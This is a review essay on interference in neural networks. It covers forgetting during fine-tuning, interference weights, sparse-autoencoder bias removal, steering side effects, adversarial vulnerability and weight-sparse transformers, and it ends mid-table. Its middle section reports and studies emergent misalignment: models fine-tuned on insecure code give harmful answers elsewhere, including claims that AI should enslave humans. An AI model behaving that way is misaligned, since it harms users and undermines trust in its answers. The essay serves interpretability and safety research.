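Freezing could also help because the model learns less. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention heads, accuracy on known facts stayed at 93 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward blocks, the model learned 94 percent of the new facts, but accuracy on known facts fell to 78 percent. Whichever parts they froze, the model forgot less when it learned less. Li and colleagues do not report how well their partly frozen models learned the first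 task, or the effect of freezing the same number of unshared components. Without those comparisons, the gains do not show that shared components need special protection.

### Conflict over storage or over outputs

Training on one task could also hurt performance on another without damaging the parts of the network that the second task depends on. For example, a model trained to label reviews might start answering "positive" when asked for a translation. Its translation score would drop sharply even if every part it uses to translate still worked.

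Li and colleagues' results for similar tasks fit this explanation. Training on one sentiment dataset improved performance on the other, and likewise for the translation datasets, in 23 of 24 cases, even though these pairs often shared about as many important connections as pairs of different tasks did. In Llama 3.2 1B, training on the sentiment dataset SST-2 improved performance on the other, Yelp, by 8 percent, with 40.5 percent of the connections shared. It also cut performance on one of the translation datasets by 99 percent, with 34 percent shared. The number of shared connections therefore does not determine whether training helps or harms, and the kind of output each task requires may matter more.

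For individual facts, Kaplan and colleagues separated the two explanations by varying the keys and the answers independently. If new facts did harm by competing for particular answers, the harm should depend on which answers they used. The researchers gave the invented places real countries, invented countries or random labels as answers, and trained on a million facts of each kind. The table shows the accuracy lost on known facts, in percentage points:

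| Names of the invented places | Real countries | Invented countries | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The names made a difference of more than 30 points, while the kind of answer made almost none, so competition between particular answers cannot explain most of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting may be a failure of recall. The model might still store Milan's country, for example, but fail to retrieve it after learning so many new answers for city-like names. Retraining the model on a few of the forgotten facts would help test this. If the others quickly returned too, that would suggest they had survived.

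A similar control for whole tasks would keep the first task's inputs the same and change only the form of its answers, for example by asking for the sentiment of a review in a full French sentence instead of one word. If translation then declined much less, the conflict would be mainly over outputs. Researchers could also give the damaged model a few example translations in its prompt, or compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect translation while ignoring all other replies. If its translation ability were intact, the model should do nearly as well on these tests as it did before the training.

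## Why can narrow training change behaviour broadly?

Fine-tuning can add unwanted behaviour as well as erase facts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In some cases they claimed that AI should enslave humans. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The earlier conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect disappears if the training data give a harmless reason for the flaws, such as use in a security class.

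Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that training that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful features with nearby directions. Another is that bad code and harmful answers both come from the same persona in the model. The third is that a broad change is easier for the model to learn than a narrow one.

### Leakage between neighbouring features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the effect to overlap between feature directions. Suppose training strengthens an insecure-code feature with direction w_c. The activations then change by approximately

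Δh = αw_c

where α is the size of the increase. Reading another feature j along its own direction gives a change of

wⱼ · Δh = α(wⱼ · w_c)

If a toxic-language feature overlaps w_c by 0.2, it rises a fifth as much as the insecure-code feature, even if no training example contains toxic language.

This is the cross-talk formula applied to a change in activations, so a separate readout direction could cancel the effect. The argument explains harmful answers to unrelated questions only if training also strengthens the insecure-code feature on those questions. Minegishi and colleagues found some evidence of this in Gemma-2 2B. As misaligned outputs became more common, the model's activations on the test questions moved towards both insecure-code and toxic features.

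In five models, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text. To compare two groups, they averaged the largest overlaps between features in one group and features in the other. They then fine-tuned each model on secure or insecure code and counted its misaligned outputs on eight open-ended questions. Before fine-tuning, no model produced any.

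| Model | Overlap of insecure-code and toxic features | Overlap of secure-code and toxic features | Misaligned outputs after insecure code | Misaligned outputs after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

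In every model, insecure code had the larger overlap with toxic text and caused more misalignment. The explanation fits differences between models less well. Overlap and misalignment decrease together in the Gemma family, but their correlation across all five models is only 0.03. When trained on bad health, career or legal advice, Gemma-2 9B also gave more misaligned outputs than the 2B model.

Minegishi and colleagues then filtered a mixture of secure and insecure code by how close each example was to toxic features. Removing the closest half cut misaligned outputs in Gemma-2 2B from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and filtering with a language-model judge left 59. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the closest half cut misaligned outputs from 62 to 27, while random removal left 53.

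The difference between 57 and 59 is too small to favour either filter. Training the 2B model on secure code alone led to 56 misaligned outputs, so both filters removed nearly all the misaligned outputs that insecure code had added. Closeness to toxic features therefore helps identify harmful training examples, but the experiment does not show that overlap spreads the harm, because examples that evoke a malicious character could also lie near toxic features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational.

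### A shared persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features, they selected the 1,000 whose activations rose most on the test questions and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask the model to play one. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

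One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that each character predicts a range of behaviours. When the model is fine-tuned on insecure code, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes such code more likely. The same character also gives harmful advice, so the model's answers to other questions change too. On this account, the toxic feature becomes more active because it helps with the training task.

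This explains why giving a harmless reason for the insecure code prevents the effect, since someone teaching a security class can write flawed code without being malicious. For the geometric explanation to account for this, the harmless reason would have to move the code's features away from toxic ones, or make training strengthen different features.

Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment is easy to reverse. Training a misaligned model for 35 steps cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. A switch between existing characters could explain the quick recovery, but so could a small reduction in a leaked feature. The speed of recovery may also be misleading, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in response length.

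### A broad change that is easier to learn

The persona explanation does not explain why the model becomes malicious in general rather than only when writing code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show that models can learn the narrow solution if training includes an extra penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But the broad solution has a lower loss, is more robust to perturbations, and has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text used in its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore favours the broad solution.

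*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives limited support for this. It varied the learning schedule but found no meaningful alternative solutions, and misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. The different schedules may have led to the same solution, so the result does not show how rare narrow solutions are.

### Where the explanations conflict

The persona and easier-solution explanations are compatible, because an existing persona could make the broad solution easy to learn. In both, the broad change helps the model learn the narrow task, whereas in the geometric explanation it is a side effect. Blocking the rise in the toxic feature should leave the narrow task just as easy to learn if the feature rises only through leakage, but should slow learning or force the model to find another method if the model uses the feature to learn the task.

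Comparing layers of different widths could also distinguish a side effect from a shared cause. Incidental overlap should shrink roughly as 1/√d as the layer width d grows, but a wider layer need not remove overlap that comes from a persona contributing to both behaviours.

However, the overlaps that Minegishi and colleagues measured for insecure-code features are too large to be incidental. In a model of width d, the largest of 100 random overlaps is typically about 2.5/√d, which is 0.05 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.04 for Gemma-2 27B. The overlaps for secure-code features are close to this level, while those for insecure-code features are about four times as large. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code and toxic language lie close together because they often occur together, for example in informal online forums. If so, the overlap is structural and could remain in wider models.

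The measure could reflect features that the two groups share. If the researchers did not exclude these, 17 among the 100 would be enough to produce the average of 0.21 in Gemma-2 2B, and the apparent leakage between neighbours would come from the shared features.

Comparisons by model size also give mixed evidence. In the Gemma family, the overlap falls roughly as 1/√d, as the leakage explanation predicts. But when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, they found more misalignment in larger models. The correlation between misalignment and parameter count was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical data. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both training runs.

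These results do not refute leakage, because parameter count is a poor measure of width. Qwen3-235B has a width of 4,096, while the smaller Gemma-2 27B has a width of 4,608. Larger models may also represent personas better or learn more from the same training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models had learned 93 percent of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. The leakage formula predicts that toxic features rise in step with insecure-code features, so the delay may occur because a feature has to reach some threshold before it changes the model's answers. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

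### Evidence for a common part

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in activations. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions. The four domains' subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones.

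Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of answers misaligned. The subspace therefore existed before the harmful training and can cause misalignment, at least in this model.

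Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow harmful behaviour, as the persona explanation predicts. But Nadaf measured that behaviour with the same alignment scores, so anything that made the answers better aligned would also have lowered the measured harmful behaviour. The experiment does not show whether the model needed the persona to learn the narrow task.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the persona findings to four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

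Models fine-tuned separately also appear to rely on the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head's output moved the original model's activations towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Picking five heads at random from each copy would produce even one shared by all three less than once in a thousand trials.

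Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads also had similar effects in different copies. After Haseeb and Tahir reset these heads, inserting their outputs from another copy restored 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned responses. These tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same weights and were trained on similar kinds of advice. Ranking the heads the same way after harmless fine-tuning would show how much of the agreement is specific to misalignment.

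### How far the common part extends

Training on insecure code may not activate the same shared component as training on bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average overlap of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had an overlap of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent.

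This is evidence against a single direction for all emergent misalignment, but not necessarily against the shared subspace Nadaf found. Nadaf measured what a model represented before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning on different datasets changed. The domains could share a persona subspace even if fine-tuning uses different directions within it.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment tended to be greater on questions more similar to the training data. They used the original models' activations to measure the distance between each of 822 questions and the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73. This figure is for groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer, so the prediction for any single question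 may be weaker.

They argue that the model has not simply become evil, because misalignment from an evil system prompt showed no consistent relationship with distance. But fine-tuning could activate a persona more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. As with edits to single facts, the overlap between inputs determines how strongly an update affects another question, while the output direction determines what changes. The distance result concerns the strength of the effect and the persona explanation concerns what changes, so both can be right.

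### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test the leakage explanation with little compute by applying a sparse autoencoder to an existing misaligned model. The leakage formula depends only on overlap, so if a harmful and a harmless feature overlap equally with the insecure-code features, their activations should rise equally on unrelated questions. If harmful features consistently rose more, leakage alone could not explain the effect.

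A more decisive experiment would change the overlap itself by retraining a model to make its insecure-code and toxic directions orthogonal. Researchers would check that the model could still recognise insecure code and toxicity, and play a malicious character when asked. They would then fine-tune it on insecure code and compare it with a model retrained by the same amount without changing the overlap. Emergent misalignment should largely disappear if leakage causes it, but remain if the cause is a shared persona.

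Researchers could test whether the persona helps with the training task by repeating Nadaf's experiment with a separate measure of narrow learning, such as the probability the model gives to new examples of insecure code. They could also run these tests on models that differ only in width, training each to the same level on the narrow task. This would show whether any leakage shrinks with width while the contribution of a shared persona remains.

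## Does interference mislead explanations and weaken robustness?

Interference can also mislead someone who tries to explain a network from its weights. To make the weights readable, researchers can rewrite a network as a larger one with a separate unit for each feature. If one layer stores feature i along wᵢ and the next computes feature j with the readout rⱼ, the connection between their units has weight rⱼ · wᵢ. Some of these connections implement the network's computation, while others exist only because directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls the latter interference weights.

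### Real and accidental connections of the same size

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, which stand for texts about football, hockey and cookery. A unit in the next layer predicts the word "goal", and it should respond at 1 to football and 0.5 to hockey. With the directions below, those two requirements fix its readout at (1, 0.5), which leaves no freedom to choose the response to cookery:

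| Feature | Direction | Weight the task needs | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hockey | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cookery | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the network links cookery and hockey to goals equally strongly. A threshold of 0.5 would silence cookery but also hockey.

In the larger network, removing the hockey connection would make predictions worse, and removing the cookery connection would improve them. This effect on the loss is the basis for one of the two main definitions of interference that Olah and colleagues consider. The other defines interference as the difference between the old and new weights after further training of the larger network. Both are impractical for a large model, because ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues therefore try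 signs of a real connection that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. Some of these look promising in toy models.

The evidence for interference weights also comes mainly from toy models. Olah and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The model is trained to return every feature unchanged, so the only real connections run from each feature to itself. In two copies trained from different random seeds, the real weights were all clearly positive, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

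Size distinguishes real weights from interference weights fairly well in that model, but it did not in a language model that Anthropic studied earlier. The apparent real and interference weights of that model's feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, the researchers put 128 features in 16 dimensions and trained a model to compute a random pattern of connections between them. They had to search for suitable settings, and found none in which all the properties they wanted lasted until training converged. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary results and to have little confidence in its claims.

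Interference distorts explanations of a single prompt less. An attribution graph traces how features influence one another on one prompt. It multiplies each connection by the value of the feature where the connection starts, so inactive features drop out. If two layers each have a million features with 100 active, only 10,000 of the trillion possible connections join two active features. The connection from cookery to "goal" contributes nothing on a football report, because the cookery feature is inactive. On a recipe, the graph would show cookery raising the score for "goal", which correctly describes what happened on that prompt.

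Some of the largest interference weights may disappear this way. In another of the note's toy models, two sets of 100 features never occurred together, and some connections between the sets had very large negative weights. A map of all the weights would show these connections prominently, although they have no effect on ordinary inputs. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. But a collection of graphs for separate prompts is not a general description of the network, and the researchers suspect that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to producing one.

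### How far sparse autoencoders separate features

Rewriting a network with one unit per feature requires a list of its features, which researchers usually get from sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) compared autoencoder features with neurons on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In the small language model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons.

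These numbers make the features look better than they are, because the feature circuits also include error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each error term counts as one part, but it is a whole vector and can carry many features at once. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance dropped severely, so the autoencoders had failed to separate some important information into features.

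An autoencoder can score well on standard tests without finding the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. An autoencoder can also split one of the network's features into several. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove the interference weights, because they come from overlaps in the network itself.

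### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

A more practical test is whether people can use autoencoder features to remove one function without damaging another. Marks and colleagues designed a method for this called SHIFT. A person inspects the features a classifier relies on and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every label right by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

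The circuit for the Pythia classifier contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. For Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set these features to zero, then optionally retrained the final classifier on the same biased data. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender. A classifier that ignores gender would match it 50 percent of the time.

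| Treatment | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons most responsible for gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
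| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

With retraining, SHIFT did as well as training on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the gain depended on choosing the right ones. This control would be weak if the random features came from the autoencoders' full lists, since most of those features are inactive on any given biography. Choosing random features from those active on biographies would make the control stricter.

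The neuron result is more informative about mixing. The researchers picked the neurons using the balanced data, an advantage SHIFT did not have. Removing them still worked much less well than SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues attribute to the same neurons being useful for identifying the profession. However, they removed only 55 neurons, the same as the number of features, and a cue spread over thousands of neurons could survive that.

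The features did not separate the two cues completely. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, automates SHIFT and scores the gain in profession accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. By that formula, removing the chosen features without retraining scores 0.86 in Pythia but only 0.30 in Gemma. In Gemma, the removal also damaged information about professions, which retraining repaired. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task in three language models with a newer method that needs fewer features. The newer method matched SHIFT's accuracy and again kept the gender figure near 50 percent.

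### Side effects of steering

Steering a general-purpose model along one feature can affect many abilities that a classifier for two professions doesn't have. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, held one refusal feature in the chat model Phi-3 Mini at a high value. Accuracy fell from 68.8 to 58.6 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and from 82.5 to 70.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model didn't refuse any of the test questions, so refusals don't explain the losses.

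Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether overlap explains such side effects by steering along 300 features in each of four models and counting how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 Small, the best predictor of this count was crowding, the average overlap between a feature's direction and its closest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, a better predictor was how strongly the direction acts on the model's output scores. Predictions were least reliable in Gemma-2 2B.

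Crowding is therefore at most part of the explanation, and the figure for GPT-2 may partly reflect the autoencoder. If the autoencoder split one of the model's features into several similar ones, their directions would look crowded, and steering along one would disturb the others.

### How small overlaps can add up

Interference weights may also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give the wrong answer. An attacker can look for a change that shifts many features slightly, with each shift pushing the same reading in the same direction, so that their cross-talk adds up instead of mostly cancelling.

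Suppose a change alters each feature i by δᵢ, and the squares of all the δᵢ add up to β². The reading of feature j then shifts by the sum over i of δᵢ times the overlap between features i and j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to that overlap. For N random directions in d dimensions, the largest shift is about β√(N/d).

With a million features, d = 12,288 and β = 0.1, the worst-case change alters a typical feature by 0.0001 but shifts the reading of feature j by 0.9, almost as much as if feature j had appeared at full strength. A random change with the same β would typically shift the reading by 0.0009. The two shifts differ by a factor of 1,000, the square root of the number of features, so interference that is negligible on average can still be large in the worst case.

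Real attackers have less freedom than this. They change pixels or words, which may not let them move a million features independently, and thresholds in earlier layers can block small changes. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the effect can build up through a network, because features disturbed in one layer disturb others in the next.

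### Tests that control the overlap

Elhage and colleagues first tested this idea on their toy networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. However, they varied superposition by making features rarer, which also changed the inputs.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the number of dimensions directly. Each input in their synthetic task contains one or more numbers for each of N classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into d dimensions and then scores the classes. The researchers could recalculate the right answer after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

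When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network gave every class an orthogonal direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. The attacks also changed the inputs much as the overlaps between directions predict. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted changes was 0.92, compared with zero for random changes. When the researchers forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

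The task partly explains why no attack succeeded. A linear network with as many dimensions as classes can compute every total exactly, so its answer is always correct. Image recognition has no such simple exact solution.

Stevinson and colleagues therefore also tested image classifiers, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared its effects on classes other than the original and the target with the effects predicted from overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

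Overlap between classes shaped the attacks when the model had few dimensions. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where class directions overlapped by only 0.12 on average, so they must have also exploited something else. This could be interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

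Shared geometry may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In the synthetic task, networks trained on unrelated inputs arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent of attacks transferred.

### What training against attacks does to superposition

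Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on attacked inputs. If superposition causes vulnerability, this training should reduce superposition, and in toy models it does. Gorton and Lewis trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks did. In the pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference of the ordinary one.

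The amount of superposition did not fully determine robustness. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Robustness also seems to depend on which features overlap and with what sign.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 trained on ImageNet against attacks of several strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them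 easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped less.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have either effect. They also start from a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly the network uses its features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

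Four equally used features give F = 4, while one feature with 97 percent of the activation and three with 1 percent each give F ≈ 1.2. The researchers divide F by the number of neurons and treat any ratio above 1 as superposition.

In small image classifiers, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features, F, when there were two classes, and cut it by up to 60 percent when there were ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity drops features.

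This could reconcile the two studies, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and may leave ResNet18 short of capacity. The measures also differ. F depends on how evenly the network uses its features and does not include the overlaps between their directions, so it could rise while harmful interference falls. It also changes with the autoencoder's size and training, and the researchers recommend it only for comparing networks analysed in the same way. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

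### Why robust training might drop features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features that attacks can easily change. To test this, Elimadi trained a 20-dimensional toy network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones whose values were 30 times smaller. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two levels where features were rarest.

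The set-up makes this outcome likely. The permitted change was at least about five times the value of a weak feature, so an attack could easily hide one or create a false one. Omitting a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as omitting a strong one. Ordinary training sometimes kept the weak features, so low importance alone cannot explain the result. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of low importance from that of vulnerability to attack. Giving weak features extra weight in the loss would separate the two.

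Adversarial training also dropped more features than ordinary training when all 100 had the same distribution. No feature was then inherently easier to attack, so training must have kept some features and dropped others that were equivalent. Elimadi selected the four levels from the range where adversarial training consistently drops more features. The proposal therefore plausibly explains one way to lose superposition, but not why F rises in wide networks with easy tasks.

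If this explanation is right, reduced overlap may be partly a by-product of robustness. A network that ignores easily changed features becomes harder to attack even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

### What is unproved for large networks

The toy experiments change superposition and observe its effect on robustness, but the ResNet18 experiments only change robustness and look for signs of superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks without a way to manipulate it there. Networks may also be vulnerable for other reasons, such as relying on patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but change easily.

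To settle this, researchers would have to reduce overlap in a large network, for example by penalizing it or using sparse weights, without training the network on attacks. They would then measure how much an input must change to fool this network and an ordinary one of equal accuracy. If superposition is a major cause of vulnerability, fooling the network with less overlap should take noticeably larger changes. If the changes are about the same size, the vulnerability mostly has other causes.

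These robustness experiments used toy networks and image classifiers, so language models need separate tests. An attacker can change every pixel in an image slightly, but in text has to replace whole words or tokens, which may change a few features a lot instead of many features a little. The calculation for many small overlaps might therefore be little help in understanding attacks on text.

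## What does it cost to keep functions apart?

Researchers can reduce interference by training networks whose functions share fewer parts. Compared with ordinary networks of the same size, these networks may predict less accurately, need more computing power or learn more slowly. These drawbacks indicate how much a network gains from sharing parts.

### Training with most weights at zero

The most direct way to separate functions is to remove connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with most weights fixed at zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

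After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again because the optimiser still updated every weight. The share of nonzero weights started at 100 percent and usually fell to its target over the first half of training. The researchers also set about three quarters of the activations to zero. They trained the models on Python code, and most models had eight layers and a width of 2,048.

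Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or removes individual neurons, attention channels (single entries in the vectors that a head uses) and connections to the residual stream. A removed part always outputs its average value. They trained the mask to minimise both the error on the task and the number of parts kept.

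The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections in the whole model, so the 32 outside this circuit may serve other functions.

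### How much smaller the circuits are

The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) at any given task error. The two models had about the same loss on ordinary text but used different amounts of compute. Removing a circuit from the weight-sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

Gao and colleagues mainly measure a circuit's size by its number of connections. This favours weight-sparse models, which have fewer connections between the same number of parts. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted parts instead and still found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models on two of three language tasks. On the third, only two of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

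Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the original model. One test used the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. By comparison, the circuit for correctly choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

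Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the pronoun from Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it could not have relied on the second method, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

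Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude that weight-sparse training fails to separate functions. The 16-fold figure therefore needs to be confirmed with a method that checks whether each part plays the same role in the circuit as in the full model.

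### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where this most changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule covers the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

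Testing a rule meant removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring it only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25 percent. The rule could also cover at most half of the text. In the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to pass reliably.

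| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
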